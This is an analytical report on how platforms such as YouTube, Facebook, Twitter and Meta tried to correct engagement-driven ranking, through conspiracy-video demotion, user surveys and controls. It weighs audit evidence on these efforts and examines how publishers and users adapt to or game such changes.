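Faddoul and colleagues had started collecting recommendations in October 2018, three months before YouTube's announcement, so they could compare the site before and after it. Every day until February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations.

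Their own classifier then used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely the video was to be conspiratorial. It caught 86% of all the conspiratorial videos in a test, and 78% of the videos it labelled conspiratorial were. The comments influenced the result most, and "they" was one of the most predictive words in them.

At the peak in late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, a drop of about 70%. YouTube's public claims therefore roughly matched what outsiders could see.

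The results are less favourable when each recommendation is weighted by the popularity of the video it appeared beside, which better reflects what people saw. On this measure, conspiracy recommendations peaked at about 6%, fell until May 2019 and then rose again. By the end of the study they were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the policy. This doesn't contradict the 70% figure, because YouTube measured watch time, stopped measuring in October 2019 and used its own definition of harmful content.

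The recommended conspiracy videos also came from different channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of them before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards, while five others went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues think YouTube was choosing which videos to demote mainly by channel, and that large channels mixing conspiracy theories with legitimate videos were escaping the demotion. They suggest the rebound may have happened because creators learned to avoid detection, because YouTube was replacing manual decisions with automated ones, or because it relaxed its criteria in response to falling engagement or user complaints.

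A fourth possibility is that the researchers' classifier exaggerated the rebound. The five rising channels included Fox News and the Science Channel, and the largest group of supposed conspiracy videos was full of words such as "moon", "aliens", "ancient" and "NASA". When Buntain and colleagues checked 28 videos from mainstream news outlets that the classifier had labelled conspiratorial, most were about unidentified flying objects, and some were plainly mislabelled. One was titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". Faddoul and colleagues adjusted for false alarms in general, but the adjustment could fail if ordinary science programmes became a larger share of recommendations.

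YouTube did best on the topics it had named. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations of videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory that the FBI had linked to a risk of violence, were still common. The researchers concluded that YouTube could detect such material and that its choice of what to demote was mainly a policy decision.

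The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so their results describe what YouTube shows to someone it knows nothing about. A person who often watches conspiracy videos could have seen very different recommendations. The researchers also started only from news and information channels, which are a small part of YouTube.

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested such histories with automated accounts. In March 2021, each account watched 40 videos promoting one of five conspiracy theories and then 40 debunking it, with ten accounts per theory. The researchers scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores.

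After accounts watched 9/11 conspiracy videos, the share of their first ten recommendations that promoted the conspiracy rose from 14% to 43%. YouTube had named this topic in its announcement, and it had almost disappeared from the logged-out recommendations. After the accounts watched the debunking videos, the share fell back to 13%. Across all five topics, the average score was 0.01 after the conspiracy videos and −0.27 after the debunking ones. The demotion evidently had not stopped recommendations from depending on a viewer's history, at least on some topics.

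Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues. They expected an improvement but found none overall. The average score for recommendations changed from −0.07 to −0.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results for the moon landing improved, but those for vaccines got worse. Among YouTube's top recommendations after a vaccine conspiracy video, the share debunking the theory fell from 77% to 19%, and the share promoting it rose from 1% to 11%.

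The earlier audit took place several months after the 2019 demotion began, close to the low point that Faddoul and colleagues observed. The comparison therefore shows only that there was no clear further progress over the next two years, not that the demotion failed. The newer accounts had also watched twice as many conspiracy videos, which could have made their recommendations worse, and the pandemic had changed what people were uploading about vaccines.

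### Did people share the videos less?

If fewer people came across conspiracy videos on YouTube, fewer might post them elsewhere. Buntain and colleagues looked for this effect in about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from October 2018 to May 2019. For each group of videos, they fitted a model of roughly this form:

ln(shares today) = a · ln(all YouTube links today) + b · ln(shares yesterday) + c · (1 after the announcement, 0 before) + d · (days since the announcement)

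The coefficient c measures any sudden change at the announcement, and d measures any gradual change afterwards. Controlling for all YouTube links matters because, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a feature that automatically posted creators' activity to Twitter, which reduced links to every kind of video.

| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that Faddoul and colleagues labelled conspiratorial | Falling about 0.8% a day | Falling about 0.6% a day |
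| All videos from 69 "alternative" political channels | Falling about 0.4% a day | Falling about 0.3% a day |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | No significant change | One-time rise of about 16% |
| Mainstream news videos | Rising about 0.2% a day | One-time rise of about 10%, then rising about 0.1% a day |

The first group's average fall of 0.7% a day would compound to nearly 60% over the four months after the announcement. Mainstream news became more popular over the same period, so the decline wasn't part of a general loss of interest in news on YouTube.

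The first result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the videos. The list contained only videos that YouTube had recommended often. Once YouTube started recommending fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could get onto the list, while people naturally stopped sharing the old ones. The list of conspiracy channels doesn't have this problem, because it includes every video those channels had published and not since removed. The researchers found no decline for that list.

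The political channels are better evidence of an effect, but sharing fell much later than recommendations did. Buntain and colleagues cite a Queensland University of Technology report in which these channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% later that month. People didn't start sharing the videos noticeably less until mid-May. The demotion could have taken three months to affect sharing, or something else could have caused the decline in May.

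Buntain and colleagues suggest that videos from conspiracy channels may have been shared more on Reddit because the channels switched to milder material or deleted their worst videos, or because YouTube promoted less extreme videos from the same channels in place of the demoted ones. Both explanations fit a penalty that starts at a threshold and doesn't affect videos just below it. However, the study counted links, and a widely posted link may still get few views.

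### Were recommendations ever the main route?

Some researchers think people watch extreme videos because they want to and find them through subscriptions and links, so critics, and perhaps YouTube itself, were wrong to blame its recommendations. Munger and Phillips argued that far-right channels grew because they met a demand that traditional media did not. If so, changing the recommendations could not have achieved much.

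The best evidence about real viewers is *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022). From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched on YouTube and what YouTube recommended to them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and "extremist" ones, such as David Duke's.

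Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. On extremist channels, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the viewing time. About 93% of views of alternative channels, and 85% of views of extremist channels, came from people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind. Viewers tended to have scored high on hostility to women and resentment of Black people in a survey two years earlier.

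To find out how often recommendations led people somewhere new, Chen and colleagues counted "rabbit hole" events, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
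| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

For a doctoral thesis, Tomkins followed chains of automatically played videos and likewise found that their content changed erratically, with little sign of steady movement towards radical politics.

Rare events can still involve many people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* equates 22% of Americans with about 55 million people, so 3% would be about 7.5 million people in less than six months, on desktop browsers alone. That estimate is very rough, because 3% of this sample is only about 35 people. The study also classified whole channels, and YouTube probably would not have treated most of Joe Rogan's videos as borderline.

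The more serious difficulty is that all of this happened after the demotion. If the demotion worked, recommendations would be a minor route in 2020 even if they had been a major one in 2018. Let r be the share of viewing that came from non-subscribed recommendations before the change. If that viewing fell by 70% and all other viewing stayed the same, then

fall in total viewing = 0.7r

share from these recommendations afterwards = 0.3r / (1 − 0.7r)

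| Share before (r) | Fall in total viewing | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 38% | 27% | 16% |
| 60% | 42% | 31% |

YouTube claimed in 2021 that borderline content gets most of its views from links on other platforms. Even if that was true in 2021, it may not have been true before the demotion.

Chen and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which covered 2016 to 2019, mostly before the change. It found that people reached 36% to 39% of far-right and similar videos from another YouTube video, and 36% to 41% from outside the site. The first range probably overestimates r because it includes recommendations to subscribers, although it leaves out recommendations on the homepage. Counting every arrival from within YouTube, even through search, would put r at about 60%. So if YouTube's 70% applied to these channels, total viewing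 of them might have fallen by about a quarter, and at most by slightly more than 40%.

If these estimates are about right, recommendations were a large route to borderline content but never the main one. Someone who shares LeCun's optimism could say that, before YouTube fixed it, the recommender did less damage than critics feared. But the estimates also imply that one of the most widely cited corrections probably left most viewing of this material in place.

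Subscriptions complicate this further. Someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would count as a subscriber in 2020, and YouTube could keep recommending the channel to them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most likely to follow such recommendations may have done so before 2019. The demotion could reduce the number of new viewers, but it did not undo the subscriptions that came from earlier recommendations. YouTube could count those subscriptions from its own records.

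## Do survey signals bring ranking closer to what users value?

Using survey answers about individual posts to rank a feed seems to bring it closer to what users say they want, though mostly by small amounts. In the best-documented case where this conflicted with the company's goals, Facebook reduced how much it lowered posts based on survey answers because people had started opening the app less often.

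YouTube's borderline policy relies on outside raters to judge videos. In an item-level survey, the platform instead asks ordinary users about a single post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they already used such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues consider better quality scores and wider use of these surveys the two most promising ways to improve ranking in the near term.

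### How a few answers become a score for every post

Facebook surveyed people about which posts were worth their time, and in May 2019 it began ranking links higher if it predicted a favourable answer (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). It extended this to photos and videos that August, and by July 2020 it was also using surveys to predict what people would rather not see.

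The platform first chooses users and items for the survey at random. Random selection matters because a small minority of users often produce most of the likes and comments, so engagement data mainly describe that minority. Survey answers can also distinguish between different motives for a like. For example, someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the awards, the singer or the dress.

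However, few people answer surveys, and those who do are not typical. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues studied a large recommender at Google whose users answered about 2% of surveys. More satisfied users were more likely to reply.

Suppose that a company questions 1,000 people who liked a video and 1,000 who didn't, and that 3% of those who liked it reply but only 1% of the others. The company gets 30 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, so 75% of viewers seem to have liked a video that only half of them liked. It can correct for this by giving each answer the weight

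weight = 1 / p(answer)

where p(answer) is the chance that such a person would reply. Each favourable answer then counts about 33 times and each unfavourable one 100 times, which restores the even split.

In practice the company doesn't know who liked the video, so it estimates p(answer) from the user's history, the item and circumstances such as the time of day. The correction fails when two people have the same data but the satisfied one is more likely to answer. Google's researchers also capped the weights, because a few very large ones would make the estimates erratic. In a live test, their corrected model reduced unsatisfying use overall. The improvement was largest among people who seldom answer surveys, while those who answer most often had slightly more bad experiences than before.

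Platforms then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It keeps some answers out of the training data so that it can check the model's predictions against them.

Because survey answers are scarce, these models rely heavily on engagement data. Meta's model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs, along with some new features of users and videos. This makes efficient use of a small sample, but the model largely learns which combinations of clicks, likes and watch time go with satisfaction. Such a model will have trouble detecting that people regret a kind of video if they behave no differently while watching it.

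Finally, the platform adds the prediction to its value model. Bakhshi and colleagues give a rare public example of the formula, from a test at Meta. If p is the predicted chance that a user would say they were likely to return for similar posts, then

new score = old score + α, if p is above 0.76

new score = old score − β · (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the score stays the same in between. The engineers set α and β, which determine how much the survey prediction can change the order. They chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions would be right. About four in ten demotions would therefore be mistakes.

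### What a correlation of 0.2 can do

One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some did better. If both follow bell curves, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average, then

expected answer = 0.2 × predicted answer

With a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and users' answers, the model accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). A post whose predicted score is two standard deviations above the average prediction is in about the top 2%, but users' answers about such posts average only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. A given user has about a 66% chance of rating such a post above average, compared with 50% for a post chosen at random.

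Weak predictions can still noticeably improve a whole feed. In a batch of 35 posts, the number X sends at a time, the errors largely cancel out if they are independent. If every post had a prediction of +2, the average answer would be 0.4 above the mean, with a standard error of about 0.17. A real feed would gain less, because the survey prediction is only one term in the formula.

Such a model is much less useful for catching individual harmful posts. It will miss many posts that a user would hate, and engagement terms may push some of those to the top. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for instance between cats and politics, so a platform may need extra survey data on the subjects where mistakes matter most.

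Some of the error comes from the answers themselves. People click carelessly, or would answer differently on another day. If half the variation in answers reflected stable opinions, a model that predicted those opinions perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with the answers. Under the same assumption, a model with a correlation of 0.2 with the answers would have a correlation of about 0.28 with the opinions, which is still weak.

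### "Worth your time" and "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tested adding a prediction of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nobody had asked the users whether the posts were true. Apparently people often consider misinformation a poor use of their time, perhaps because it tends to come with clickbait and other things they dislike.

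The 12% is a fall in views of misinformation, not in its share of the feed. If 50 of every 1,000 political views had been of misinformation, the change would have cut that to 44. The test was too short for publishers to change what they posted, and the published account doesn't include the effect on how much people used Facebook.

That effect determined what happened to another survey signal the same year. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report, describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate "bad for the world" and demoted the posts it identified. Very widely seen posts tended to get that rating.

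In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of times people opened it, a metric called sessions. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary, adding that this was why it tried something else. Its next experiment demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. People's feeds kept a larger number of objectionable posts than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change.

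Users therefore got a real but smaller improvement. To see how a wider demotion can achieve less, suppose that the strong version halved the views of 100 bad posts, each with 1,000 views, and so removed 50,000 views. A weak version that cut the views of 200 such posts by 15% would remove only 30,000. (These numbers are invented, since Facebook published none.)

Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne told the Times that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. This is compatible with what the team wrote, since a fall in sessions can be the deciding factor without being the only one. Osborne also said the people talking to the Times had no power over such decisions, but the Times had seen the summary itself.

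The report doesn't give the size of the fall in sessions or the length of the test, and both matter for judging Facebook's choice. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos also reduced viewing at first and then increased it within three months, so sessions might eventually have recovered under the stronger demotion. Or people may have opened Facebook less because they had less to be angry about, in which case the fall would have been permanent and users might have welcomed it.

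### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a February 2023 audit of Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that on Twitter.

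| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that users liked Twitter's ranked tweets slightly better overall, so the ranking wasn't generally showing them tweets they disliked. For politics, however, they modestly preferred the newest tweets. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet from the newest-first set would be rated higher than one from Twitter's ranking about 55% of the time.

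Comparing the two sets accounts for whom people follow, so Twitter couldn't attribute the extra hostility to users' choice of accounts. When asked, users also say they don't want more hostility than that choice suggests. This is evidence against the idea that they secretly want it, though it relies on what they report.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty available. The tweets in this feed were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's.

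But almost all of the drop in hostility came from leaving out attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. The new feed was also less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents, and it left readers feeling no better about those opponents than Twitter's own feed did.

This is arguably a success, since people got the tweets they had asked for. It is a problem only if the platform also wants users to hear from opponents, or wants fewer attacks on anyone, and asking individuals what they want to see can't measure those goals. YouTube makes a similar point about accuracy. Some viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming the earth is flat, so the company lets its quality rules override the survey score.

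The two aims may be easier to reconcile than the simulation suggests. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed had much less of that hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. A real platform could also choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from the other side. These were scarce among the twenty in the simulation, about half of which were there because Twitter had predicted engagement.

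The simulation used people's real answers, but a platform has to predict them. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, it would get only about a fifth of the gain in stated preference from the same pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the audit captured single moments, so it can't show how people's wishes would change after months with a different feed.

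### Meta's surveys of video viewers

Meta has since published results from surveys that it built into live rankings. For the "retentive relevance" study, it asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. It collected 63,708 answers between December 2024 and January 2025. It also asked separate samples whether a video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

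Bakhshi and colleagues compared the questions by trying to predict who would come back to watch videos the next day.

| Information available to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour, content and user data only | 78.0% |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% |

A "worth your time" answer added nothing to what Meta could already predict from behaviour. Worthwhile videos may still bring people back. The company's data may already have captured their effect, or the effect may take longer than a day. But a team that chose its survey question by this test would drop the question closer to what users value and keep the one that better serves the company.

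The two questions overlap a good deal. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, the correlation between likelihood of returning and "worth your time" was 0.63. The difference matters most for people who use a platform more than they would like. Someone who scrolls late into the night and regrets it could honestly say that a video wasn't worth the time and that they would very likely return.

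In a 14-day experiment, Meta adjusted its ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three more for every 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Complaints fell by much more, with reports of content down 1.4% and use of the "not interested" button down 2.6%. The change thus did more to remove videos people disliked than to bring people back. The 2025 preprint presented the method as a way to serve users' long-term interests, but the version published in 2026 adds that the results don't establish any longer-run benefit to users.

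The model that Meta described in January 2026 for Facebook Reels uses the question about interests. Meta's old rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with 48.3% of the matches the rules identified. The new model had an accuracy above 70%, meaning that it correctly labelled more than 70% of all videos, whether or not they were matches. Social Media Today compared these two different statistics as if both measured how often Meta's recommendations matched users' true interests, before and after it used the surveys.

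Meta published both statistics for both methods, along with recall, which is the share of the real matches that a method finds.

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

On a like-for-like comparison, precision rose by 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12. The figures also reveal how many videos were real matches. If M is that share, P the precision and R the recall, then

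1 − accuracy = M · (1 − 2R + R/P)

M is about 39% in both columns, so labelling every video "not a match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The new model's precision of 63.2% is clearly better than the 39% that random guessing would achieve, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

None of these percentages measures how much of a user's feed matches their interests. Better evidence comes from a live test with more than 10 million users, in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If these are relative changes and 39% of ratings were high before, about 41% were high afterwards. Meta measured this gain with the same kind of survey ratings the model had learned to predict, so it could partly reflect skill at pleasing people who answer surveys. But engagement also rose, by 5.2%, and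 violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%.

Effects of a few percent seem typical. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model on another platform that also corrects for who answers. After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of surveyed users who called content inappropriate by 2.06%.

### How the question affects the answer

Platforms' experience with question wording suggests that survey answers are an imperfect measure of user satisfaction. Researchers who build these systems sometimes treat survey answers as the truth and behaviour as only indirect evidence of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, describes questionnaire feedback as directly reflecting a user's true satisfaction.

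Participants at Cunningham's workshop had often found that users gave very different answers when asked whether a post made them angry and whether it would make people angry. People may be reluctant to admit to a reaction they readily attribute to others. Answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also differ, but that is because the questions are about different things. A user can enjoy a cruel joke and think the world would be better without it.

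Platforms find it hard to get survey respondents to choose anything but the top two points of a five-point scale. Many mediocre posts also count as "worth your time", so answers to that question do little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has tried to get around this with a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Only one of those options is negative, so the scale can distinguish degrees of enthusiasm but not degrees of dislike.

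A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it will produce. Several platforms said they had tested wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. According to former employees, Facebook settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as a way to support demotion models.

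Choosing a survey question because its answers support the company's plans needn't be dishonest. If users independently dislike what a classifier labels as misinformation, their answers are evidence that they would approve of what the classifier does. In a 2019 survey that asked whether a comment was of high or low quality, high ratings correlated with less bullying and more "love" reactions, which suggests that users and integrity staff often agree. But a company that tries ten questions and keeps the one that supports its plans has learned less about users than the answers to that question suggest. It could reduce the problem by choosing the question before looking at the results, or by publishing the wordings it rejected.

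Facebook continued to add survey questions. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of questions about whether people found posts inspirational and which topics they wanted to see more or less of. People had complained of seeing too much politics, and Facebook planned to ask them about posts with many angry reactions. Gupta also wrote that engagement would remain one of many ranking signals.

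### Why not let users set the ranking themselves?

A user control is a setting or button that lets people directly change what they see, such as "see less like this", a muted word or a switch to a chronological feed. Controls involve less guesswork than surveys, because the person who states a preference is the one whose feed changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) calls controls the most robust evidence of what users want in the long run, where they are available and people use them.

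Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users touched any control other than the follow button. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them, but so few people used them before that even a tenfold increase may leave participants in the minority.

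Low use of the controls could mean that people are content with the default, don't know about the controls, or have tried them and seen no change. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) noted that researchers knew relatively little about whether YouTube's buttons worked or whether users knew of them and trusted them. Meta's internal surveys found that young users were overwhelmed by the prospect of changing their notification settings, which suggests that people who keep the default aren't necessarily content with it.

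Even when few people give feedback, a platform can learn from them and use what it learns to rank posts for everyone. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still trained a model on light negative feedback, such as tapping the X that hides a post, to predict what each user would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and answers that posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common.

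These are among the larger published gains, and Facebook obtained them by combining two kinds of stated preference. It trained the model on responses to the button and used the survey as an independent check, which is a stronger test than measuring success with the question the model was trained on. Anyone can press a button at any time, including people who want to bury someone else's posts. A random survey is harder to exploit because the platform decides whom to ask.

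### Do survey terms have to pay for themselves?

A platform that adds a survey term to its ranking formula still applies its usual launch tests, which often include sessions or daily users. In the "bad for the world" experiments, Facebook adjusted the strength of the term until it passed these tests. A platform can do the same with any formula that has adjustable weights, such as α and β. The survey then affects the order of posts only up to the point where people start using the platform less.

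How much this costs users depends on how often their interests coincide with retention. Suppose that a company tests many survey terms, that their effects on user value and on retention both follow bell curves centred on zero, and that the correlation between the two effects is c. Among the terms that would help users, the share that would also lower retention is

1/2 − arcsin(c)/π

If c is 0.6, the company would reject about 30% of the terms that help users. If c is 0.9, it would still reject 14%. A retention test can be a reasonable guide most of the time, but the improvements it blocks would tend to be the ones that help people spend less time on a platform they overuse.

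Platforms can fairly reply that what users say they value often agrees with engagement and retention. Meta's Reels test improved survey ratings, engagement and retention together, and its "retentive relevance" test reduced complaints while slightly increasing visits. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that a better experience for users and growth for the platform are naturally aligned. Several companies at the workshop also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and the company's definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question in 2024, so Meta's later results add useful evidence.

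But the published record probably overstates the agreement. Companies choose which experiments to write up, and an engineering team has little reason to report a survey term that pleased users but reduced visits. The Times learned of the clearest public example of such a result, the "bad for the world" test, from an internal document.

Outsiders also can't see how much weight platforms give survey signals. YouTube says it measures satisfaction as well as watch time, while the Mozilla Foundation argues that the evidence suggests the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Both could be true if the ranking formula includes survey signals but gives them little weight. Meta calls its boost for videos with high predicted interest "modest".

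The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that outside researchers regularly ask a platform's users whether they regret the time they spend there or feel they have lost control of it. This check wouldn't depend on the company's formula or its launch rules. If regret rose along with sessions and satisfaction scores, the platform would be keeping people without giving them what they value, and this would appear as a success in its own retention tests.

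## How do publishers, users and the ranker itself adapt to a correction?

After a platform corrects its ranking, publishers learn what the new formula rewards, some users learn to influence what other people see, and the recommender keeps learning from everyone's behaviour. Any of these can weaken the correction. In one large experiment, a campaign to reduce late-night viewing increased it. Signals that are hard to fake are more reliable, but people can still game every signal platforms use.

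### What publishers and parties did after 2018

When BuzzFeed complained to Facebook in autumn 2018, it cited its own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". Hagey and Horwitz report that the post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to earn full points under Facebook's 2018 metric, they counted as much as 480,000 likes from the same people. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals got little attention. Peretti wrote that junk science, gross images and extremely disturbing news were also doing well.

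Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

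Many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. But a party that gives up attacks while its rivals keep using them will lose attention to those rivals. If all the parties stopped together, each might keep about the same share of attention. No party could bring that about alone, but Facebook could change the incentive for all of them at once.

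It's hard to say how much the ranking changed political debate. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period began before the new ranking, and the Catalan crisis would probably have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

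Creators also act on beliefs about ranking that may be wrong. *The Pin of Shame* (2025), an interview study, describes creators who pin an abusive comment where everyone can see it, partly because they hope the algorithm will reward the controversy. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which creators who thought algorithms favoured provocation adjusted what they made. If a platform stops rewarding anger without announcing it, such creators may carry on as before until they notice. Announcing the change could make them adapt sooner, but it would also give people hints about what to exploit next.

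### Engagement bait and one-character comments

Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" as an example of engagement bait. Facebook staff categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that detects bait, and Facebook began demoting such posts in December 2017. Pages that repeatedly used bait faced a stronger demotion, which Facebook phased in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt. Posts asking for travel tips, donations or help finding a missing child were exempt.

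Facebook therefore anticipated the crudest way to exploit the new ranking a month before it announced that ranking. But at first the demotion covered only posts in English. Facebook extended it to Polish on 25 June 2018, to bait in comments that November, and to spoken bait in videos in January 2019. Polish pages could thus use bait under the new ranking for about five months without this penalty.

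Single-character comments were an even easier trick. Merrill and Oremus report that each one counted as much as 15 likes, so twenty friends who each typed a full stop would add as much to a post as 300 likes. Facebook didn't exclude such comments until more than two and a half years after it launched the metric. That rule alone wouldn't stop someone from typing two full stops, though it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone tried.

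### Pages that copied popular posts

A publisher can copy posts that have already done well instead of working out what a ranking formula favours. In 2019 Jeff Allen, who then worked at Facebook, wrote an internal report on pages that did this, most of them run from Kosovo and Macedonia. He found that the operators ran all of the 15 largest pages for Christian Americans and 10 of the 15 largest for Black Americans, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021).

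These pages depended heavily on the ranking. Menczer (2021) notes in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* that 75% of the people who saw the pages' posts hadn't followed any of the pages. Facebook's system had put the posts in their feeds.

Copying a popular post works because people have already responded to it. If one original post in a hundred becomes a hit, a publisher has to make about a hundred posts for each success, while a copier can take the one that worked. Operators of clickbait pages could also earn money from advertising. Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* that the two companies were paying them millions of dollars.

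An academic study gives a smaller figure for the reach of deceptive pages, though it may not have covered the same pages. CSMaP's *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that 49 networks reached at least 36.8 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of the platform's active adult users in the country.

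### Users who report, block and boost

Some people report, block or hide posts to change what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. A small group can have a large effect because reports are rare. If a post would normally get one report in 10,000 views, ten people acting together can make it look eleven times as objectionable.

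Some platforms limit how much reports can count. Others have tried giving each user a trust score, which can determine whether a report lowers a post's rank immediately or sends it to a human reviewer. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its reviewers check first. When a reviewer decides, a false report wastes some time but needn't reduce the post's reach. A cap takes less work, but it also limits the effect of honest reports on posts that deserve hundreds of them.

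Users can also boost posts on purpose. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also presents a game-theoretic model, first released in 2025, of a movement whose members promote material they think an algorithm is suppressing.

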